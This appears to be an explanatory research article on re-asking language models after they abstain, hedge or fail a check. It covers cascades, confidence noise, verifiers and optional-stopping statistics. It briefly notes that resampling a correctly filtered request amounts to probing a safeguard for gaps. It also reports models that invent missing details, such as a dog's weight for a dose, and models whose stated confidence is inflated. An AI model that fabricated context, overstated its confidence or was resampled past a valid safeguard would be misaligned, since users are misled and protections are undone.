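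An abstention from a more cautious model was weaker evidence that a problem was hard. The penalty-10 model abstained on 878 problems, and the always-answering model got 75.2% of those right. Abstaining could still be reasonable under the penalty-10 model's scoring rule, because an answer has to be right more than 91% of the time to be worth giving, and answering with 75% accuracy would lose heavily.

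The check shows how a different model performed, and re-asking the cautious model itself could give better answers, as it did on the puzzles.

### Passing abstentions to a bolder model

In a cascade, a problem that one model abstains on goes to a different model instead of back to the same one. The researchers began with the penalty-10 model and passed unanswered problems to the models trained at penalties of 5, 2, 1 and 0, in that order. They reported running totals for the mathematics problems, so each later model's contribution is the difference between its total and the previous one.

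| Model | Right answers added | Wrong answers added | Share of added answers wrong | Selective error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 4% | 4.2% |
| Penalty 5 | 19.8% | 2.6% | 12% | 6.1% |
| Penalty 2 | 4.1% | 0.9% | 17% | 6.7% |
| Penalty 1 | 1.9% | 0.6% | 25% | 7.2% |
| No penalty | 1.4% | 3.1% | 68% | 10.0% |

The middle two columns of answers are shares of all the problems. The whole cascade got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 draws per problem, about as good as re-asking the penalty-1 model. These totals don't show how poor the last answers were. The no-penalty model answered fewer than 5% of the problems but gave almost a third of the cascade's wrong answers.

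The later models' answers are worse both because these models face the harder problems that earlier models left unanswered and because they are more willing to guess. The table cannot separate these two causes. Only the first applies when a single model is re-asked, so its later answers need not get worse as sharply.

At a penalty of L = 3, the penalty-5 and penalty-2 models gain points, the penalty-1 model roughly breaks even, and the no-penalty model loses about 8 points per 100 problems. A user with that penalty should leave out the no-penalty model and accept abstentions on the remaining 4.6% of problems. Someone who receives only the final answers can do this only if each answer is labeled with the model that produced it.

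On the puzzles, the cascade did worse than re-asking. It got 88.1% right and 11.5% wrong, while the penalty-1 model, re-asked up to 64 times, got 92.5% right and 7% wrong. The authors favour the cascade because it used 2.2 draws per puzzle, while re-asking needed 16 to 64 to reach a similar accuracy. But this compares an average for the cascade with upper limits for re-asking. The penalty-1 model answers four in five puzzles on the first draw, so with a limit of 16 draws it averages at most four per puzzle.

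### Redrawing after a breakdown

Some responses contain no answer because the model breaks down partway through. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, Jha (2026) studied a large model after removing three quarters of its "experts", the specialised parts it switches between. The smaller model needs much less memory, but it often repeats the same passage until it runs out of tokens. Jha's script stopped such responses and tried again, up to a total of three draws. It kept the first finished program, whether or not it was correct, as a user who re-asks keeps the first answer.

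On 130 programming problems, the model solved 89 on the first draw and 104 after redrawing. Of the remaining 26, 16 ended with a finished but wrong program, 9 were still stuck in a loop, and 1 failed in another way. Coverage was therefore 92% and selective error 13%. Jha doesn't report how many first-draw programs were wrong, so the change in selective error is unknown. But since there were 175 draws in total, redrawing added at most 10 wrong programs along with the 15 right ones.

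Looping is a malfunction, so resampling a model that loops doesn't override any doubt it has stated. The resulting answers can still be poor. Under the same rule, two other models that Jha cut down in the same way ended with selective errors (error rates on the questions they answered) of 39% and 52%.

Jha added the redraws after he noticed that running the model again rescued looping problems about as often as the repair he had trained. He then allowed redraws both with and without the repair, so that he would not credit the repair with the effect of extra draws. The same precaution makes sense for any method said to recover answers from abstentions, since running the model again would have produced some of those answers anyway.

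### How often an abstention gives way

Two other experiments give some idea of how stable abstentions are, though neither re-asked a model until it answered.

Agents are less consistent when they should abstain than when they should act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks that an agent should carry out with tasks that it should not. When the researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash twice at temperature zero, the outcome changed on 8.0% of the tasks that called for abstaining and 2.4% of those that called for action. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.5, each run three times, showed the same pattern. The overall scores barely moved. GPT-5.5, for example, handled between 52.6% and 55.1% of the pairs correctly in each run. A stable average can therefore hide many tasks on which an agent abstains in one run and acts in the next.

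*What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) used questions about people in which the text leaves out the information needed to decide, so "unknown" is the only correct answer. The researchers trained copies of the same small model by the same recipe, changing only the random seed. Between 1.7% and 22.9% of one copy's abstentions became answers in another. These figures compare different copies, so they don't measure the effect of re-asking. But in the three-outcome model, c is zero and e is 100% for such questions, so every answer gained by re-asking is an error.

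### Would the results hold for facts?

Mohamadi and colleagues report re-asking models only on puzzles and mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and the prompt contains all the information the model needs. The models were small, and their training rewarded them for abstaining with one exact phrase. Commercial models abstain or hedge in many different words, and users usually don't know how the developer trained the models to use them.

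The same researchers did train models on medical exam questions, which depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. Abstaining was much less effective there. The penalty-1 model answered 54% of the questions in the main test set, and 41% of those answers were wrong. The always-answering model got 50.1% of all the questions right, but only 37.6% of those the penalty-1 model mostly abstained on. Guessing among the four possible answers would get 25% right. If re-asking got 37.6% right, it would lose points even at a penalty of 1.

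Training a model to abstain on factual questions may not work well. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried several versions of such training on Qwen3-14B and found no consistent gain. They had more success training a separate component to judge the model's answers and withhold the doubtful ones. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own confidence, this component raised coverage on trivia questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective error from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of factual questions, which it had not been trained on, it scored worse than abstaining on every question would have.

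## Telling an informative abstention from a spurious one

Re-asking is easiest to defend when an abstention is unrelated to the question's difficulty. If a server fault destroys one response in ten at random, the unanswered questions are no harder than the others, so a second draw raises coverage and leaves the selective error unchanged. An informative abstention marks a question the model is more likely to get wrong, so the answers that re-asking adds will be less accurate than those already collected.

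| Cause | Effect of re-asking with the same prompt | What may work better |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | Sound, if failures are random | Repair the fault or allow a longer response |
| Refusal by a filter | Sound if the filter made a mistake, harmful if it didn't | Explain a harmless request more clearly |
| Effect of the prompt | Mostly useless | Change the prompt |
| Missing information | Harmful, because the model must invent a detail | Supply the information |
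| Lack of knowledge | Harmful for facts, sometimes useful for reasoning problems | Look the answer up |

### Failures and refusals

Technical failures include time-outs, responses cut off partway and answers in a broken format. As with Jha's looping models, resampling after one of these failures doesn't override any doubt the model stated. But the failures are not always random, since a long, difficult problem is more likely to exhaust a model's token limit than an easy one. Whoever writes the script should define a failure by an error code or broken syntax, much as a laboratory needs an identified fault before it discards a test result.

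A refusal is weak evidence of whether the answer would have been right. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* that a model may refuse on safety grounds even when it could comply. Retrying a harmless request that a filter blocked by mistake is reasonable, and Inspect's retry_refusals option does this. If the filter was right to block the request, resampling amounts to searching for a gap in a safeguard. "I can't help with that" could be a refusal or an abstention, so software should rely on the stop reason where the provider reports one.

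### Questions that lack information

In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog. The vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but the owner doesn't mention the dog's weight. Resampling can't supply the weight, so any definite dose has to assume one. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes such errors as answers to a different question from the one the user asked. The mistake is hard to spot because the arithmetic may be correct for, say, a 10 kg dog.

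Missing context is only one of six reasons to abstain in *AbstentionBench*. The others are unclear intent, a false premise, a matter of opinion, events too recent for the training data, and a question whose answer nobody knows. The owner can add the dog's weight, but more detail won't help when nobody knows the answer.

A user who re-asks such a question may well get an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less on average than versions without this training. The reasoning models often invented the missing context and gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning expressed uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. Newer models may do better.

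### Abstentions caused by the prompt

The clearest evidence of needless abstention comes from Ling and colleagues, who gave models true-or-false logic questions. The models often chose "Unknown" when the prompt offered it, but they chose an irrelevant word, such as "Cerulean" or "Triangular", almost as often when it replaced "Unknown". An extra option had little effect on ordinary four-option questions, where the models chose it at most 7.4% of the time.

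The researchers conclude that models imitate the form of abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty. That may be too strong, because one model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The model may have been really uncertain and used the only option that let it say so.

The researchers estimate how many of these abstentions were needless from the models' 66.1% accuracy on the skipped questions after the extra option was removed. They assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses with a 50% chance of being right. If it knows a share k of the answers, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, which makes k about 32%. Out of 100 abstentions, about 32 were therefore needless because the model knew the answer. If it had to answer all 100 questions, it would guess about 34 of the others correctly and get about 34 wrong.

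The 32% depends on the coin-toss assumption. A model with a 66% chance of being right on every question would have the same overall accuracy but would know none of the answers for certain. Accuracy also varied widely around the average, from 52.5% to 83.4% across combinations of model and question set. The lowest, for GPT-5.4-nano, was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

Whether to force these answers depends on the penalty for errors. At L = 1, forcing 100 of them gains about 32 points. At L = 3, it loses about 36, so a user with that penalty would do better to keep the abstentions, even though a third of them were needless.

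Re-asking without changing the prompt recovers fewer answers. The models abstained again on all three redraws for 66.1% of these questions (by coincidence, the same figure as the accuracy), so three more attempts would have produced an answer to only about a third of them. Repeated abstention doesn't prove that the prompt was responsible, because a model may also keep abstaining on a question it cannot solve.

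Asking a model why it abstained doesn't help much either. When models were offered two explanations, that they were incapable or that the question was unanswerable, they chose the second in at least 94.6% of cases, even though all of those questions had answers.

Removing the "Unknown" option also eliminates correct abstentions. The models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of a separate set of undecidable questions, compared with 34.5% of the decidable ones. In a batch with 100 questions of each kind, they would abstain about 120 times, and about 85 of those abstentions would be correct. Forcing an answer to all 120 would produce roughly 23 right answers and 97 errors.

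Other changes in wording can also sharply raise or lower abstention. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user who insisted on a claim raised gpt-oss's abstention rate by 41 percentage points when the evidence was neutral. A confident earlier statement from the assistant lowered Gemma's rate by 32 points. The researchers could not tell whether the increase came from the user's insistence or from the request to confirm a claim that the evidence didn't support.

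### Abstention also follows confidence

Abstentions still carry some information about what a model knows. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in four phases in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 four-choice factual questions.

In the first phase, the models had to answer every question, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen answer. They used a separate set of questions to adjust these probabilities so that, for example, answers given with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

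In the second phase, GPT-4o could abstain. It did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would skip, with about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or topic. At 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

In the third phase, the researchers changed the internal activity of a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, to make it more or less confident. Its abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the lowest confidence setting to 7.0% at the highest, which is good evidence that low confidence causes abstention. In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models how confident they had to be to answer, and the models abstained more often when the required level was higher.

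But confidence differs from accuracy, and the questions GPT-4o skipped were not much harder for it than the ones it answered. If it was 69.1% accurate on the questions it chose to answer in both phases, it must have got about 60% of the skipped ones right when it had to answer. The gap was similar for Gemma. As the researchers raised its confidence, the accuracy of its answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, which implies the added answers were right about 51% of the time.

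These findings are compatible with those of Ling and colleagues. Kumaran and colleagues describe a model as abstaining when its confidence falls below a threshold, and a prompt can move that threshold without changing the model's knowledge. In their own prompt, they warned the models that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one, and that it was better to be safe than sorry. That warning probably accounts for some of GPT-4o's abstentions.

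The questions a model skips can be much harder than the ones it answers. This was true of the Qwen3-8B model that answered from retrieved documents and of Mohamadi and colleagues' penalty-1 model in mathematics. Researchers had trained both models to abstain. The difference in difficulty depends on the model, the task and the prompt, so a figure from one system doesn't reliably predict the figure for another.

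### How stable the signals are

A single abstention is weak evidence if a trivial change would have removed it. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods for detecting questions that a model can't answer. Shuffling the answer options could reduce agreement with the original result to about 40%.

That figure combines two measures of overlap, one for the questions that a method accepts and one for those it flags, so it doesn't mean that 60% of abstentions disappeared. The method closest to ordinary abstention adds a "none of the above" option and flags a question if the model picks it. After a shuffle, this method made the same decision on 91–93% of questions, but of the questions it flagged in at least one version, it flagged only 16–25% in both. Overall agreement was high because the models rarely picked "none of the above", so most questions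 went unflagged both times. Adding extra spaces to the prompt reduced consistency about as much as shuffling did. The main tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent.

An agent's results can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Over three runs in *AgentAbstain*, GPT-5.5's result changed at least once on 16.2% of the tasks that called for abstaining and 9.6% of those that called for action. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 37.3% and 23.2%. A model's abstention rate over many draws is therefore better evidence than the result of a single draw.

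Variation between answers is useful evidence too. In *When Models Hesitate*, a student workshop paper, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) gave 130 prompts to four models, drew five responses to each and kept the most common answer. When all five responses agreed, the answer was wrong 9.5% of the time, compared with 61.6% when they differed. A user who stops at the first answer after an abstention doesn't see whether further answers would agree with it.

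Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though. In 40 of the 101 errors, a model gave the same wrong answer five times. The overall result also overstates how well the method works on factual questions, because it includes prompts that asked for text in a particular form, such as valid JSON. For those prompts, the comparison covered only whether each response met the requirement. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, disagreement predicted errors with a score of 0.96 on those prompts but only 0.66 on multiple-choice questions.

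### When a valid answer was available

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) showed how much current models differ on a benchmark of Arctic science questions. It tested eight models on two versions of 194 questions. One version included the right answer among four options, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. Both let the model abstain, and each model received each version three times.

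OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time when the right answer was available, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. When the researchers removed the right answer, Astra's abstention rate rose to 74.1%. If half the questions had a right answer available and half did not, only 54% of Astra's abstentions would fall on questions without one, so an abstention is weak evidence that the right answer is missing.

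Astra's abstentions may have prevented many errors, even though Wilcox and colleagues count abstaining when a valid option is present as a false abstention. A valid option doesn't help a model that can't recognise it. The reported rates imply that when the right answer was available, Astra was right about 92% of the time it answered. Sol answered almost everything and was right about 58% of the time. If Astra did no better than 58% when made to answer every question, it would get only about 37% of the skipped ones right.

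That 37% is an illustration, because the researchers didn't force Astra to answer the questions it skipped. Its real accuracy on them could be much higher, and if so, many of the abstentions were needless. Software also wrote and checked the questions without expert review, so some of the supposedly valid answers may be wrong.

### A test for informativeness

A forced-answer test can show whether a model's abstentions are informative. The test needs questions with known answers, similar to those the model will face in use.

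1. Set aside questions that have no valid answer, because a forced answer to them is always an error.
2. Draw 20 responses to each remaining question, using the normal prompt and a fresh context each time. Count abstentions separately from refusals and technical failures.
3. Put the questions on which the model abstained in at least half the draws in one group and the rest in another.
4. Ask every question once more with a prompt that requires an answer.
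5. Compare the accuracy of the forced answers in the two groups.

Forcing answers in both groups matters because the new prompt may reduce accuracy. The 20 draws make the grouping more reliable. If a model abstains on a question 30% of the time, it has a 5% chance of abstaining in at least half of 20 draws, which would put the question in the wrong group. With five draws, the chance is 16%.

Suppose a tester has 300 questions and the model mostly abstains on 45 of them. When forced to answer, it gets 30 of those 45 right (67%) and 230 of the other 255 (90%). The difference is 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 38 points, so the abstentions are informative.

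A much smaller test would have been inconclusive. With 40 questions and only six in the abstained group, the same accuracies would give a margin of error of about 39 points either way. To find out how many questions are needed, the tester can use a standard approximation for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, with groups of equal size:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For 66% and 90%, n is about 43 questions per group. If the model abstains on 15% of questions, the tester needs about 290 questions to get 43 in the abstained group. The 20 draws on one question count as one question.

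Even when the groups clearly differ, whether to force an answer depends on L. At L = 1, answers that are right 67% of the time are worth having, even though the abstentions were informative. At L = 3, answers must be right more than 75% of the time. The interval for the 45 abstained questions runs from about 53% to 80%, which is too wide to tell whether the model is above that threshold. Telling 66% from 75% would take about 190 abstained questions.

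The 20 ordinary draws also directly show what answers a user who re-asks would get, because on many questions in the abstained group the model will have answered at least once without being forced. The tester should average these answers within each question first, so that a few questions with many answers don't dominate the result. The forced answers show what would happen if the prompt no longer allowed abstention, including on questions where re-asking never produces an answer.

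In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a version that needs only two runs. The first run lets the model abstain, and the second forces an answer to each question it skipped. From the results, they estimate the rank correlation between a question's chance of an abstention and its chance of a wrong answer. A value near 1 means that the model abstains most on the questions it is most likely to get wrong, and a value near 0 means that its abstentions don't indicate which questions those are.

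When Pan and colleagues used different prompts to make five models more or less cautious, this correlation changed much less on average than the abstention rate did. The method has to assume a particular statistical relationship between the two chances because one draw isn't enough to measure how often a model abstains on a question. Twenty draws measure that rate directly but take at least ten times as much compute.

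## Re-asking until the answer sounds confident or passes a check

A user may also re-ask when the model has answered every time, because the answers so far were hedged, had low stated confidence or failed a test. The user might stop at the first answer without a hedge, the first with a stated confidence of at least 80%, or the first that a verifier accepts. Each rule selects answers by a signal that is only partly related to correctness. If the relation is weak, the user ends up with an answer that looks better than the others without being better.

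### The highest of several readings

In an invented example, a model gives the same date every time a user asks, and such dates are right 60% of the time. The confidence it states varies from one answer to the next and is normally distributed, with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The user accepts the date only when the stated confidence is at least 80%.

A reading of 80% is two standard deviations above the average, so a single draw has a 2.3% chance of passing. With ten independent draws, the chance that at least one passes is 20.6%, just as a researcher who keeps running significance tests will eventually get a significant result by chance. The user has learned nothing new about the date, which still has a 60% chance of being right.

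| Draws | Chance that at least one reading is 80% or more | Highest reading, on average | Chance that the mean reading is 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 60% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 68% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 20.6% | 75% | under one in a billion |
| 100 | 90.0% | 85% | practically zero |

The last column shows the result of averaging the readings instead. The mean of ten readings has a standard deviation of 10/√10, or about 3 points, so it almost always falls between 54% and 66%. With more draws, the mean gets closer to the true value while the highest reading moves further from it.

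A user who sets no limit on draws will need 44 on average to get a passing answer, and the confidence reading on the accepted answer will average 84%. A threshold of 80% suits someone who loses four points for a wrong answer and gains one for a right answer (L = 4). If 60% of accepted answers are correct, that person loses an average of one point per accepted answer.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts met the same problem when choosing between projects. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average. This is because an option can have a high estimate because it is good or because it was overestimated, and picking the highest favours both.

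*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, but its true value is no higher than the best option's true value. Since the best option's estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate can't be too low on average, and is normally too high. For equally good options with independent errors, the highest of three estimates overstates the truth by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54. In the example with the date, 1.54 standard deviations are about 15 points.

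When draws give different answers, choosing the most confident one may still be sensible. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. The overstatement shrinks when the options differ in true value. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, picking the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time and overstates the chosen option's value by 0.54 standard deviations, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their own figures. So a user can reasonably keep the most confident of ten answers, as long as they don't report its confidence as the chance that it is right.

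Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand. Suppose a model's true accuracy varies between questions around a mean of 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the noise in each reading has the same standard deviation. A single reading of 80% should then get the same weight as the starting expectation of 60%, which gives an estimate of 70%. If ten readings average 61% and the highest is 80%, the best estimate is about 61%, because it uses all ten. If a user reports only the highest reading, no one else can make this correction.

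### How much stated confidence varies

The noise in the example is realistic. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.63 between a model's confidence ratings for the same answers to the same questions in two runs. If both runs were equally noisy, about 37% of the variance in the ratings was noise. Noise of 10 points would then fit a model whose ratings have a standard deviation of about 16 points across questions. The prompt in the second run supplied the answer, though, so some of the difference may come from the change of prompt.

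Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change a model's stated confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), models rated fixed answers to trivia questions again under equivalent prompts, and the wording alone moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of the answers across a confidence threshold of 80%. The format in which a model must express its confidence also affects the result, and *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that stated confidence is not a stable property of a model. A user who tries several phrasings until one gives a high figure is therefore also selecting on noise, even if the answer never changes.

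Averaging removes this noise but leaves any error that all the readings share. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that the models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Averaging ten such readings would not close that gap. The models got only 16–29% of the questions right, and stronger ones may be better calibrated. To correct for overconfidence, a tester has to compare stated confidence with accuracy on questions with known answers.

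### What a passing answer is worth

Stated confidence, the absence of a hedge and a unit test can all serve as pass-or-fail checks. Let p be the chance that a draw is right, T the share of right answers that pass, and F the share of wrong answers that pass. If a user redraws until an answer passes, the chance that it is right is

accuracy = Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p))

and the average number of draws is 1 / (Tp + F(1 − p)). Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, use these formulas to study how imperfect verifiers affect repeated sampling. The number of draws doesn't appear in the first formula, so late answers to any one question are as reliable as early ones, just as they are when a user re-asks after an abstention.

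When right and wrong answers pass equally often, T and F cancel and the accuracy is p. This happens in the date example, where 2.3% of draws pass whether the date is right or wrong, so 44 draws do not improve accuracy.

Re-asking is worthwhile when the lack of a hedge is a better sign that an answer is right. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right, and that it leaves out the hedge in half of its right answers but only a tenth of its wrong ones. The first answer without a hedge is then right 88% of the time, and getting it takes about three draws on average. Waiting for a confident answer therefore works well for this model, though it is useless for the model with the date, and the two may look the same to the user.

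T and F must describe different draws on the same question. If a model sounds more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, its confidence can be a good guide to accuracy overall even if it sounds equally confident in its right and wrong answers to any one question. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found a mild version of this in a verifier that scores software fixes. It scored a right fix above a wrong one 79% of the time when the fixes could come from different tasks and 75% of the time when they came from the same task. In *UniScale* (2026), another verifier scored right answers above wrong ones about 81% of the time over 105,840 samples. That figure pools samples from 210 questions, so it doesn't show how well the verifier would choose between redraws of one question.

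A stricter threshold doesn't always solve the problem. As the threshold rises, accuracy depends more and more on which answers get the highest scores. If right answers are three times as likely as wrong ones to get those scores, and p is 60%, accuracy levels off at about 82%. If only right answers get them, accuracy reaches 100%.

Dorner and colleagues prove that a tester generally can't predict from results at a lenient threshold which of these will happen. Two verifiers can give the same accuracy when the user draws a few answers and very different accuracies when the user draws many. The researchers saw this with a small Qwen model on a school mathematics question. A tester who plans to use a strict threshold therefore has to test at that threshold, which will take many draws because few answers will pass.

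### Code redrawn until it passes its tests

Programming is convenient for testing this because code either passes a set of unit tests or fails. Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, each with a small number of tests. They used those tests as the verifier, then checked the passing programs against HumanEval+, which has the same exercises but many more tests. They sampled at least 200 programs per exercise from each model, and 1,000 from one weak model so that few exercises would have no passing program.

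One exercise asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also turned decimals into whole numbers. The program passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed a fuller set of tests.

Such errors limit what redrawing can achieve. With unlimited draws, nearly every exercise gets a program that passes, but the tests get no better at separating right programs from wrong ones. The weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. For some models, even unlimited redrawing could not match the accuracy of a single draw from GPT-4o.

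The researchers also looked for the best limit on the number of draws. They put each model's 200 programs in random order 1,000 times and scored the first program that passed, giving 1 point if it was right and subtracting a penalty if it was wrong. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was at most five draws for all four models in the main comparison, even though the scoring deducted nothing for the draws themselves. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero draws.

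Their model of easy and hard tasks shows why the limit is so low. For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimate that 87% of draws are correct on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and that 42% of tasks are hard. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. The figures below apply these estimates to 100 tasks.

| Attempt on which a program passes | Right | Wrong | Share wrong | Points gained at L = 1 | Points gained at L = 4 |
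|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 16% | +44.9 | +11.8 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 42% | +2.3 | −16.1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 58% | −1.1 | −12.8 |
| 4 or later | 4.4 | 7.3 | 62% | −2.9 | −24.8 |

The ceiling is the sum of the second column, about 72 right programs out of 100. The share of wrong programs rises with each attempt because the easy tasks soon drop out. At L = 1, a second attempt is worth making but a third is not. At L = 4, the user does best to accept a program that passes on the first attempt and otherwise give up.

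In the experiment, the share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. A gradual rise allows more draws, especially when errors do little harm.

Stroebl and colleagues presented the paper at a conference in 2026, but its models date from 2024 or earlier, so the limit of five draws is no guide to current models. The ceiling exists for models of any age wherever some wrong answers pass the check and the user cannot tell them from right ones.

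### Stronger models and more judges

A better model changes both parts of the calculation. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the original HumanEval tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models do worse, because the two papers use different denominators for their "false positive" rates. The ceiling depends on the share of passing programs that are wrong, which Iyengar's rate doesn't measure.

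Invented numbers show how both can be true. If a weak model is right 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass the tests, 17% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only 3% of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests miss a larger share of them. Anyone who moves to a new model should therefore measure again how often wrong programs pass, rather than rely on the rate for the old model.

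When there are no tests, a second model can judge the answer. Unlike resampling the answer, judging the same answer several times can average out noise in the judgements. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that repeated evaluation, finer-grained scores and separate criteria all make a model better at verifying long tasks.

More judgements don't help when the judges share a mistake. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. One randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, while a majority of nine such verdicts accepted 95.5% and 53.4%. If 60% of the answers to a problem were right, keeping only those that one judge accepted would raise the accuracy to 73.4%, and keeping only those that the majority accepted would raise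 it to 72.8%.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. Using nine verdicts instead of one cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of questions that ended with a right answer by 4.8 percentage points when the system had 64 draws to choose from. A trial on questions with known answers is therefore the way to decide whether to add judges.

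### Right answers that fail and bad reasoning that passes

A check can also reject right answers. This matters little if the user can redraw freely, since the right answer will probably come up again, but it matters more when there is only one attempt. In Iyengar's data on software agents that fix faults in real programs, accepting only fixes that scored at least 0.5 lowered the share of faults fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. That may still be worthwhile for someone who would suffer more from a bad fix than from none.

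False rejections do the most harm when the system can't go back. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested a search in which a verifier scores partial solutions and discards the low-scoring ones. With one solution per problem, this search found right answers to over 20% more school mathematics problems than plain sampling did. With 32 solutions per problem, it found about 5% fewer, often because the verifier had discarded every partial solution that could have led to the right answer. The two models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. A user who redraws complete answers avoids this danger with any model.

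Whether a check is good enough also depends on what the user needs from the answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions whose final answers matched the reference. Some of the reasoning contained unjustified assumptions, skipped steps or errors that happened to cancel out. The gap between the automatic and human scores persisted as the number of draws grew, and flawed reasoning was more common on harder problems. These flaws don't matter to someone who needs only the number, but someone who wants to reuse the method may have picked a bad one. The study didn't include models trained to reason at length, so its rates may not apply to them.

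### Checks that never pass a wrong answer

If F is zero, the formula gives an accuracy of 100% for any p above zero, as long as some right answers pass. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a formal proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Redrawing until a proof passes does not reduce correctness, however many attempts it takes, and failing to accept a right proof only leads to more attempts.

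A check that rarely passes wrong answers can still give unreliable results when the model is seldom right. Suppose that 1% of draws are right, and half of those pass. If no wrong answer ever passes, the user gets a right answer after 200 draws on average. If one wrong answer in a thousand passes, the user gets an answer after about 167 draws, and it is wrong 17% of the time. So the harder the question is for the model, the fewer wrong answers the check can let through before the result becomes unreliable.

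Even a perfect proof checker shows only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Wang and colleagues point out that translating ordinary mathematics into formal statements is still a major difficulty. If the model writes a new translation on every draw, redrawing until a proof passes may select a statement that is easier to prove than the original question. To prevent this, a person who understands the question should choose the formal statement before the first draw and keep it for every draw.

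## What the statistics of optional stopping says about re-asking

Optional stopping means using the results so far to decide whether to collect more data. A researcher does this by adding patients to a trial until a new drug seems to work, and a user does it by re-asking a model until it gives an answer. Statisticians have disagreed about the practice since the 1940s, and only some of their results apply to re-asking.

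### How repeated tests produce false positives

Researchers often compare two treatments with a significance test, which gives the probability, called the p-value, that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they observed. They call the difference significant if the p-value is below 5%. When the treatments work equally well, a single test therefore gives a false positive 5% of the time, and each further test raises the probability of getting at least one.

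Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this effect in 1969. McPherson explained it to doctors in a two-page note in 1974, and *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits that note with making the problem widely understood. The middle column of the table, from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978), gives the chance of at least one false positive when researchers retest all their data after each new batch. The last column gives the chance if every test used only new data, which is 1 − 0.95ᵏ for k tests.

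| Number of tests | All data so far, tested again | New data for every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |

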